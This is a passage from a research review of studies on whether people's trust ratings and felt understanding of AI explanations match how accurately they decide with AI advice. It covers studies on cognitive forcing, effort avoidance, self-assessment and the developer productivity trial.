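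A more accurate questionnaire would not solve the problem in these experiments. If people had judged perfectly how well they could predict the model, they would have rated the simple visible formula highest, yet they were worse at correcting large mistakes when they could see that formula. How much this matters depends on how common odd cases are. On ordinary apartments, the simple formula did no harm, but in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight facts made the least accurate estimates of any group with a model.

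### Explanations that reassure without informing

An explanation can also raise ratings without teaching people anything. Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that explanations with no real information about an answer can produce about as much stated trust as real ones. Lakkaraju and Bastani reported in 2020 that misleading explanations can increase people's trust in a model.

Professionals may be harder to impress with an uninformative explanation. In 2024, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested three fraud analysts on real orders from a large online retailer (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*). The analysts could approve each order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They first worked from the order details alone, then with a risk score from the retailer's model, and finally with the score and an explanation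 listing the six facts that had influenced it most. Three established methods, including LIME, produced these explanations. For comparison, the analysts also saw explanations that listed random facts and others that listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of a customer's internet address. They reviewed 500 orders in each of the seven conditions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues measured how much of its possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. The loss was 8.9% with the risk score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, but none of these differences was significant. Two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per order. Yet the analysts said "I'm sure" more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by more than ten percentage points, and they tended to rate their information more highly.

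Participants' ratings distinguished the real explanations from the fake ones. With the fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse, although they still had the same order details and score. Yet the real explanations did not help their decisions any more than the fake ones, which led to losses of 9.0% for random facts and 9.7% for irrelevant ones. High ratings here reflected an explanation's relevance to the order rather than its usefulness.

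The study has two weaknesses. First, all three analysts went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of their growing confidence. It cannot explain why their confidence fell again with the fake explanations, which came last. Second, the results may depend on who the analysts were, since there were only three, although no others were available for this work.

### Explanations and suggestions from language models

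Language models can write fluent explanations for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on students from technical fields in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In each visual puzzle, the students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and they earned money for each correct answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence at each stage, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The AI's answer improved their accuracy, but their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Half the explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the others were heatmaps that marked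 the parts of the picture that had most influenced a specialised puzzle-solving network.

In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups and worked on ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. There was no evidence that students did better when they also saw explanations, heatmaps or the AI's probabilities for each option than when they saw only its answer. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

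The students also rated how well they understood. Those who read the language model's explanations gave an average rating of 4.10 out of 5, and those who saw probabilities gave 4.21. Students with explanations corrected only 13 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, while those with probabilities corrected 30 of 80. As in the food experiment, nearly equal ratings accompanied a large difference in error detection. The evidence is only suggestive, because differences in error detection across the groups just missed significance (p = .055) and the two groups saw answers from different AIs, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

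People can feel that they understand more even when an AI gives no reasons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community conversations, most of them about vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The workers chose from a list of themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Those who saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 later reported a better understanding of both the task and the community's concerns than those who saw no suggestions.

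Workers were not faster with the suggestions. In the main set of conversations, they took an average of 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although an added question about whether the suggestions were helpful may account for part of the extra time. They also did no better on two check questions mixed in with the task. These were a weak test of understanding because the researchers had chosen questions that nearly everyone agreed on. Workers failed them only 11.6% of the time overall, which left little room for improvement.

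GPT-4's suggested labels changed what the workers concluded. When workers labelled the quotations on their own, the majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels. When they saw the suggestions, the majority agreed with between 81% and 87%. Without suggestions, the majority labelled only 4 of 200 quotations as showing people basing their decisions about vaccines on data, but with one form of suggestion they labelled 19 that way. The workers with AI felt that they understood this community better, and they had formed a different picture of it. The task has no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show which picture was more accurate.

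### When the feeling may be accurate

Cohen and colleagues also found a task on which the explanations helped and people's ratings reflected this. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers again chose the questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, got six of the ten right. Some students saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the AI's probabilities for each option. The table compares the results with those of two groups from the puzzle experiment.

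| Task and support | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 4.10 | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 4.21 | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI explanation | 4.40 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 3.85 | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 3.26 | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
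| LSAT, answer only | not asked | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

(The accuracy of 57.0% is calculated from the two columns before it.)

Students who read the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

The LSAT explanations may have helped because students could check them. The question, the options and the explanation are all in words, so students can compare each step of the argument with the text and may find the step that fails. For the visual puzzles, students have to turn a description back into shapes and positions before they can check it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason among others. The two experiments also used different AIs, so the better explanations may have come from the better model.

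On the LSAT questions, the kind of support with the highest rating for understanding also produced the most accurate decisions, and the one with the lowest rating produced the least accurate. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on ratings, but three designs would line up like this by chance one time in six. Each student also saw only four wrong answers. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

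Felt understanding can also miss a real benefit. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to judge from personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI that was right 80% of the time helped four of the five groups. People without AI were right in 78.0% of cases. Those who saw only the AI's answers scored 79.0%, and those who also knew its overall accuracy scored 79.6%, neither of which was a significant improvement. Those who saw its confidence in each answer scored 82.5%, and those who saw how accurate it had been for similar people scored 81.5%, and both of these groups did significantly better than people working alone. (The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed in other ways.)

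At the end, participants in the groups with AI rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions" from 0 to 100. Their ratings did not differ significantly between groups. That makes sense, because people can learn from a confidence figure when the AI is likely to be wrong, but not how it works. The figure helped when it was accurate. People followed the AI's mistakes less often when the figure was low, but more often when it was high.

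A rating of understanding is therefore more likely to predict good decisions when the explanation contains something people can check themselves, and when the question is about the skill they need. "Could you tell if this answer were wrong?" is closer to that skill than "Do you understand how the AI works?" Timing probably matters too. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the mechanism, so people may judge their understanding of an AI more realistically if they first have to predict its next few answers. None of these experiments tested whether ratings given after such an attempt better predict which mistakes people will catch.

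## How mental effort separates liking from accuracy

People tend to avoid thinking hard. Checking an AI's advice takes thought, so a design that makes people check it may improve their decisions but get lower ratings. Experiments show that such designs can help people catch an AI's errors. The evidence that people dislike them is weaker than it first appears, and people can like a design that makes checking easier.

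### How people avoid mental effort

Psychologists had long assumed that people avoid mental effort as they avoid physical effort, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew of no direct test when they wrote *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two on-screen decks of cards. Each card showed a number. People said whether a blue number was less than five or whether a purple number was even. Both decks contained both colours, but the colour changed from the previous card on 10% of turns with one deck and on 90% with the other. Switching between the two questions takes more concentration than repeating the same one.

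People chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other. They weren't trying to finish early, because they believed the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Nor does avoiding mistakes explain the choice, since the fourteen people who had a higher error rate with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The twelve people who said they had never noticed that one deck switched colours more often chose the easier deck 71% of the time.

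*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar result from about 800 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQ scores avoided the harder option slightly more (a correlation of .21), which suggests that finding a task too hard isn't the only reason people avoid effort.

Effort also tends to feel unpleasant. *The unpleasantness of thinking* (2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people rated their effort and feelings during 358 tasks, and found a strong link between more effort and more negative feelings. Frustration might also make a task seem more effortful, so the link doesn't prove that effort causes the feeling. But *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) found that people gave up substantial rewards to avoid effort by doing an easier version of a memory task, and gave up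 more as the alternative became harder.

Rewards can offset this reluctance. In another experiment by Kool and colleagues, people filled or cleared a grid of coloured squares. After a sudden change to the grid, they tended to keep their old strategy even when switching would have let them finish sooner. This tendency was weaker in people who earned one or ten cents per completed grid. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* adds that choosing the harder deck in the card task earned people nothing, so the card task's result may not apply where effort clearly brings people closer to a goal. A professional who will have to answer for a wrong decision has more reason to check an AI's advice than someone who earns a flat fee for a 15-minute online study.

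### Learning more while feeling that one has learned less

Effort can also distort students' ratings of their teaching. In 2019, Deslauriers and colleagues reported that students preferred passive instruction and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active classes, which demanded more thought. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite this result as a reason to expect the same conflict between preference and performance when people use AI advice. They also cite evidence that people understand and remember some charts better when the charts are harder to read, but do not necessarily prefer those charts.

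Other studies of teaching have found that active classes, which are more demanding, sometimes get lower ratings and sometimes higher ones. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students enjoyed the active sessions more than the lectures, felt they learned more from them, and were more likely to want all their courses taught that way. The paper suggests that such experienced students may be better at judging their own learning.

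### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before diagnosis can interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such measures improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about biases in advance. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful analysis, and Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely apply the slow kind to an AI's explanations. On this view, people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. This could explain why even uninformative explanations can raise trust.

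An online experiment with 199 people tested three forcing designs. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, estimating how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. The AI identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

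Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same explanation but changed how people reached it:

- With "on demand", people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- With "update", they used a two-step setup, answering alone before they saw the suggestion.
- With "wait", they watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

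Some participants worked without AI for part of the study. Each person used two designs, with 12 scored meals for each. The AI was wrong about three of the 12.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

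When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with the plain designs. They accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time, down from 64%. They still did much worse than people without AI, who found the right ingredient in about half of the same meals. By this measure, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice.

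Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging by the figures in the table, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with the plain designs and 67% with forcing. This loss of about 5 points on three-quarters of the meals nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong. People did become more selective with forcing, because they rejected wrong advice much more often and right advice only a little more often. But they were still far less accurate than the AI, whose first suggestions were right for both choices on 75% of the meals.

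As with the two kinds of explanation in the food experiment, the better design depends on how often the AI errs. If people behaved the same way with a different AI, forcing would help them find the ingredient only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. For getting both choices right, the threshold would be about 56%. These estimates are rough because small changes in the averages would change them a lot.

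### How people rated the forcing designs

After using each design, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Buçinca and colleagues state in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings only weakly support this.

| Statement | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs | Plain and forcing differ significantly? |
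|---|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the AI's suggestions | not asked | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |

People found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not find the task more difficult, trust the AI significantly less or want to use the system significantly less. The experiment could have missed a modest difference. Based on the reported test, average trust with forcing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 points lower than with the plain designs to almost the same. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly from each other in ratings or accuracy, so the data can't show that the most effective one was the least popular.

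The claimed trade-off rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it more, or were more eager to use the system, made fewer correct choices. People with more trust also accepted the wrong ingredient more often, but not the right one significantly more often. Those who found the task harder were better at finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right.

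These correlations could appear even if all the designs worked equally well. Some people trust any AI more than others do, and they tend to accept more of its mistakes, as they did in the face-matching study by Carragher and colleagues. A person's trust can therefore predict their accuracy without showing that a design people trust less will lead to better decisions. The correlations between trust and accuracy also come only from meals where the AI was wrong, so a person who rejected all advice would appear to judge it very well.

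People who were keener to use the system were worse at finding the ingredient when the AI was right, even though following its advice would have helped them. They may have been less skilled at doing the task alone, and so more grateful for any help.

Even if forcing does lower trust, effort may not be the reason. Suppose a participant decides that the rice is the main source of carbohydrates and then sees the AI suggest replacing the chicken. They have caught a mistake they might have missed if the AI had answered first, so they have good reason to trust it less. If trust falls because people dislike the waiting and clicking, a designer could look for a less tiresome way to make them think. But if it falls because they have noticed that the AI is wrong about a quarter of the meals, their lower trust is more accurate and the designer should not try to raise it.

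### Who benefits from forcing

People differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions and split participants into high and low halves. They wanted to know whether forcing would mostly help people who already had an advantage. The high half did get both choices right more often, for 44% of meals compared with 23% for the low half.

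| | High half, plain | High half, forcing | Low half, plain | Low half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Average trust | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefited the high half and might widen the gap between the two groups. When the AI was wrong, both halves became much better at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 points, but only the high half became significantly better at getting both choices right. Its gain was 9 points and the other half's was 3. That 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain it.

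Forcing significantly lowered both trust and the wish to use the system in the half of participants with higher need for cognition, but lowered neither in the low half. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people dislike forcing because of the effort, since people who enjoy thinking should then have minded it less. Perhaps they would have checked the advice anyway and found the extra steps annoying. They may also have drawn stronger conclusions from the AI's mistakes, although the low half caught nearly as many wrong ingredients without losing trust. Buçinca and colleagues suggest giving stricter forcing designs to people with low need for cognition, who may benefit more and seem willing to accept them.

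That would require a questionnaire that identifies people who avoid effort. An experiment with 50 people found that those who reported more self-control avoided effort less. But a later study, *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, compared 217 people's answers about their willingness to make a mental effort with their choices in a task like the one with two decks, and found no relation. So what people say about their willingness to think hard may be a poor guide to when they will do it, much as stated trust is a weak guide to reliance.

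### Making it easier to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they would gain from a correct answer, and they accept the advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth it.

A simple formula shows what this implies. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *B* the value of a correct answer to the person deciding. If checking always reveals and corrects a mistake, it is worth the effort when

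(1 − *a*) × *B* > the cost of checking.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer gains a person 10 cents on average when a correct answer earns 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when it earns one cent. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking a 50-cent answer gains only one cent on average. People therefore have less reason to check a better AI, even if each remaining mistake does just as much harm.

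Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with 731 people in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could spot the mistake by following the line. Participants got feedback on their answers during practice but not during the test.

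In small mazes, people accepted about as many wrong answers with the highlighted route as without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this because people could easily solve these mazes themselves. The researchers expected the route to help in medium-sized mazes, but it made no clear difference. In large mazes, it reduced overreliance, and an additional analysis found that it also increased accuracy.

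The researchers then compared the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". Both described the AI's whole route, but people had to trace the written version step by step. People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

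The last study measured revealed preference, using Westbrook and colleagues' method for putting a price on mental effort. Seventy-six people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much people would give up for the explanation. In medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 credits more for the highlighted route than for the written directions. The difference is worth only about two cents, but in these mazes the explanation people paid more for also helped them reject more of the AI's wrong answers.

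Preference and accuracy did not always match. People gave up about 17 credits more for the highlighted route in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, although it had not clearly reduced overreliance in either. They probably gave up the credits to save effort. Preferring less effort helps accuracy when the design makes checking easier, but it can reduce accuracy when the design only makes checking seem unnecessary.

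The mazes also gave the explanations an unusual advantage, because each wrong answer came with an error that anyone could see. Many real explanations only list the facts that influenced the AI most, and such a list may look just as sensible when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also begun two earlier studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effects did not seem large. Many participants had skimmed the longer passages for key words, so the harder version may not have been hard enough. The account is plausible, but its best evidence comes from a task with unusually large differences in effort.

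The studies don't show how stated trust changes when checking becomes easier. The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results and left its role to future work. They also expected need for cognition to change how much explanations helped in large mazes, but found no support for this.

### When effort and liking have to conflict

Both approaches can reduce overreliance, but they should affect ratings differently. A forcing design gives people an obvious reason to complain because accepting advice unchecked, as many would have chosen to do, becomes harder. An explanation that is easy to check gives them no such reason, because it makes the right answer less tiring to reach. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly say that forcing makes it harder to rely on the AI, and note that it also made people rely less on correct advice.

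Forcing people to think can work only if their own thinking would expose the AI's mistake. Participants in the meal experiment could see the rice in the photograph, but even without AI they got both choices right for only 18% of the meals that the AI got wrong. More thought could not have helped much with the rest. This may be one reason the results of forcing designs vary. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions if they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the same setup increased overreliance in the student task of Spillner and colleagues, where thinking more about a student's record could not settle the answer.

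Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision most, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. Similarly, the ten-second pause in *Adjust for Trust* appeared only when people's trust was high. Being selective also saves time. Adding a 30-second wait to only the ten most doubtful of 100 cases takes five minutes, instead of 50 minutes for all of them.

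Some conflict will remain even with a well-chosen forcing design, because the person who makes the effort is often not the one who suffers from a mistake. A doctor may be right that a pause makes their work more tiring, but the pause may still help the patient. The doctor also feels every pause, but only a few change the diagnosis, and the doctor may never learn which ones.

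## Whether people can tell how well they did

People's ratings of an AI system can reflect how much it helps them only if they can see the benefit. Many decisions give no prompt feedback. A lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In most of the experiments on AI advice, people can form some idea of how well they did, but that idea is a poor guide to their score and a worse guide to how much the AI helped.

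### Why the benefit is hard to see

To judge what an AI adds, people have to know how many decisions they got right with it and how many they would have got right without it. Feedback gives them the first number, but they have to guess the second even when they learn every correct answer, because they didn't make those decisions without the AI.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had participants use an algorithm's advice to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether borrowers would default. Participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's.

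Some tasks give people almost no clues about how well they did. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When they saw the answers of an algorithm that was right 87% of the time, and were told that it was accurate, they were right about three-quarters of the time. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice this improvement from the reviews alone.

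AI may also remove clues that people normally use to judge how well they did. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers weaken the feeling of difficulty that usually prompts people to check their work. It also names a lack of feedback as one cause of shallow self-evaluation.

Even when people learn the right answer after every decision, a short run of results can mislead them about whether a tool helps. Suppose a tool raises someone's accuracy from 65% to 71%. If they make 20 decisions with the tool and 20 without it, there is about a 40% chance that they will get no more right with it. They would need around 200 decisions of each kind to have a 90% chance of getting more right with the tool. Most of the experiments described so far asked for ratings after 40 decisions or fewer.

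### Estimating one's score on a reasoning test

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. Participants had to send ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) at least one message about each question, and could send as many as they liked. They estimated several scores before and after the test. The researchers compared their results with those of 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study, and with 100 runs of ChatGPT answering the questions by itself.

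| Score out of 20 | Actual average | Estimate before the test | Estimate after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| People without AI | 9.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 16.5 | 17.7 |
| Gain from using ChatGPT | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

(The actual score without AI comes from the earlier study, while the estimates are what participants thought they themselves would score. The last row is calculated from the first two.)

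Participants overestimated every score, and their average estimate of 16.5 was higher than the best score anyone achieved, 16. But they ranked the scores correctly, thinking that they did better with ChatGPT than they would have alone and that ChatGPT would have done slightly better without them. Most would have answered correctly if asked only whether the AI helped.

But they may not have learned this from the test. Their estimates hardly changed between the beginning and the end, and those for themselves with ChatGPT and for ChatGPT alone became slightly less accurate. People who expect an AI to help will say afterwards that it helped, and when it does help, this looks like good judgement. Fernandes and colleagues cite experiments in which people also overestimated the benefits of a sham AI system.

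Participants' estimates had a correlation of .32 with their actual scores, so the better of two randomly chosen participants would give the higher estimate about 60% of the time. Most of this correlation came from low scorers, who gave somewhat lower estimates. Average estimates barely differed among people who scored 14, 15 and 16 (17.4, 17.4 and 17.7). Scores with ChatGPT were also bunched closely together, which weakens any correlation. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of .21), so a company can't assume that its most technically minded staff will report their own performance most accurately.

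After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer from the same person were compared, the right one had the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ratings would therefore help people a little in choosing which answers to recheck.

The first study took its data on people working without AI from the earlier study, and it didn't pay participants for accurate estimates. A second study, with 452 people, included its own group without AI and paid for accuracy. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

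### When people get the direction wrong

People in the reasoning test overestimated a real benefit, but people can also report a benefit when AI makes them worse off. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The trial followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

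The trial measured speed rather than the accuracy of decisions, but it is useful here because the developers had more feedback than most people who take AI advice. They could see how long each task took but not how long it would have taken them without AI, and they seem to have estimated that largely from what they had expected. Writing prompts and waiting for output may also feel less like work than writing code, which would make the time seem shorter.

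The slowdown may no longer hold. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial worked an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers worked an estimated 4% faster, a result also compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable, partly because developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. If the estimate for the returning developers is about right, someone who still believed that AI saved them 20% of their time would now be nearly correct, even though their judgment had not improved.

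### People who overrate themselves

Misjudging their own ability could also affect how people use AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people who answered logical reasoning questions in a two-step setup. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After the first set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and the researchers grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, exactly right or too high.

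| | Estimate too low | Estimate right | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when only they were right | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and did much worse. He and colleagues conclude that these people relied too little on the AI because they overestimated their own ability. This is plausible, and it fits an experiment they cite by Schaffer and colleagues, in which people who said they knew a task well reported more trust in an assistant but relied on it less.

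The way the groups were formed would produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose every participant estimated four correct answers out of six. Those who scored three would count as overrating themselves and those who scored five as underrating themselves, even though they all gave the same estimate. Cause and effect could also run the other way. Because the AI was usually right, people who rejected its advice would tend to score lower than they thought, which would put them in the overrating group.

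The bottom row of the table is a sign that this happened. People who overrated themselves gave up their own right answers more often than the others, even though they were more reluctant to follow the AI in general. Too much faith in their own judgement should have made them keep those answers more often. The AI was wrong on only two questions per set, so this row rests on very few decisions. A cleaner test would measure people's self-ratings on one set of questions and their reliance on the AI on another.

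### After the AI is gone

If people can't separate their own contribution from the AI's, they may also misjudge what they can do without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using Othello, a two-player board game won by whoever has more discs at the end. Participants played the last part of three games against a computer that made the best possible moves. In the first game, 111 people could talk to an assistant based on GPT-5.5, to which the researchers gave the best next move. They played the other two games alone. Another 100 people played all three without AI.

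People who had the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. They also rated their success higher, at 3.14 versus 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 7, so in this game the ratings matched the results.

In the next two games, the people who had used the assistant did about as well as the others. They finished with 0.25 more discs on average, with a plausible range from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. But they rated their own success higher than the others did (2.95 against 2.51), a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = .007). Someone who saw only these ratings would have concluded that practice with the AI had made people better players.

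The ratings do not show which group was mistaken, since a rating of 2.95 cannot be converted into a number of discs. The people who had used the AI may have rated their later games higher because of their earlier success. The others had lost the first game badly and may have rated themselves more harshly as a result.

Within each group, though, people with more discs tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of .41 among those who had used the assistant and .43 among those who had not. The ratings were therefore moderately good for identifying the players who had done well (person-level prediction), but comparing them between groups would misidentify which arrangement had produced better players (design-level prediction).

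Li and colleagues describe four players in detail, and these cases show that individuals could notice a large change in how well they did. One player asked the assistant for every move, narrowly won with 33 discs, and rated their success 6 out of 7. Playing alone, the same person averaged 24 discs and gave a rating of 1. Another lost the first game with 19 discs and rated it 2, then averaged 36 discs alone and rated those games 5. The researchers chose these players as extreme cases, so most people's results would have changed less, and the change would have been harder to notice.

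The second of these players had called the assistant unhelpful because it told them to think about the opponent's options when they wanted to know the best move. Across all players, those who asked for the answer more often did better in the first game and worse afterwards. If people rate an assistant by how well the first game went, they will tend to favour asking for answers, which goes with weaker play later. The study did not assign people to different ways of using the assistant, so it can't show that asking for answers caused the weaker play.

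### When ratings and accuracy agreed

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, February 2026) found that people rated their own performance highest with the design that helped them most. Thirty-two people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge while sensors recorded their mouse movements and skin conductance. When the readings suggested that someone was struggling, the system offered an explanation from a small language model, Llama 2.

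Each person answered 20 questions with each of three versions. All three offered the same kind of help but adjusted its timing differently. The first version learned from each answer and became quicker to offer help to people who needed it. The second made the opposite adjustments, and the third made random ones.

| Timing of the help | Accuracy | Self-rated performance | Offers of help accepted per person |
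|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted to the person's needs | 62% | 3.38 | 9.8 |
| Random | 55% | 2.78 | 6.8 |
| Adjusted the wrong way | 51% | 2.75 | 6.0 |

Accuracy and self-rated performance were both statistically significantly higher with the first version, so a developer who had chosen by those ratings would have picked the most accurate version. The ratings hardly differed between the other two versions, but their accuracy was also fairly close.

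Participants were in a better position to judge how well they did than those in most of the other studies. They tried all three versions within about an hour, so they could compare them from experience. People also often know whether they know a fact. If a question asks how a turbocharger works, an explanation of the word can help someone who would have guessed recognise the right answer. Advice about a borrower or a defendant leaves people about as unsure as before.

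Another possible explanation for the agreement is that people felt they did well because the first version was pleasant to use. They accepted more help from it, found it less effortful, and rated it as more efficient, more dependable and more concerned with their interests. In this experiment, the help people liked also improved their answers. With a system that gave confident wrong answers at convenient moments, people could have felt they did well even as their answers got worse.

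### Whether feedback brings ratings closer to results

One remedy is to tell people how they did, which He and colleagues tried between their two sets of questions. Half the participants answered four more questions, then saw the correct answers and explanations of any wrong choices. The AI gave bad advice on two of the four, so these participants also saw it fail.

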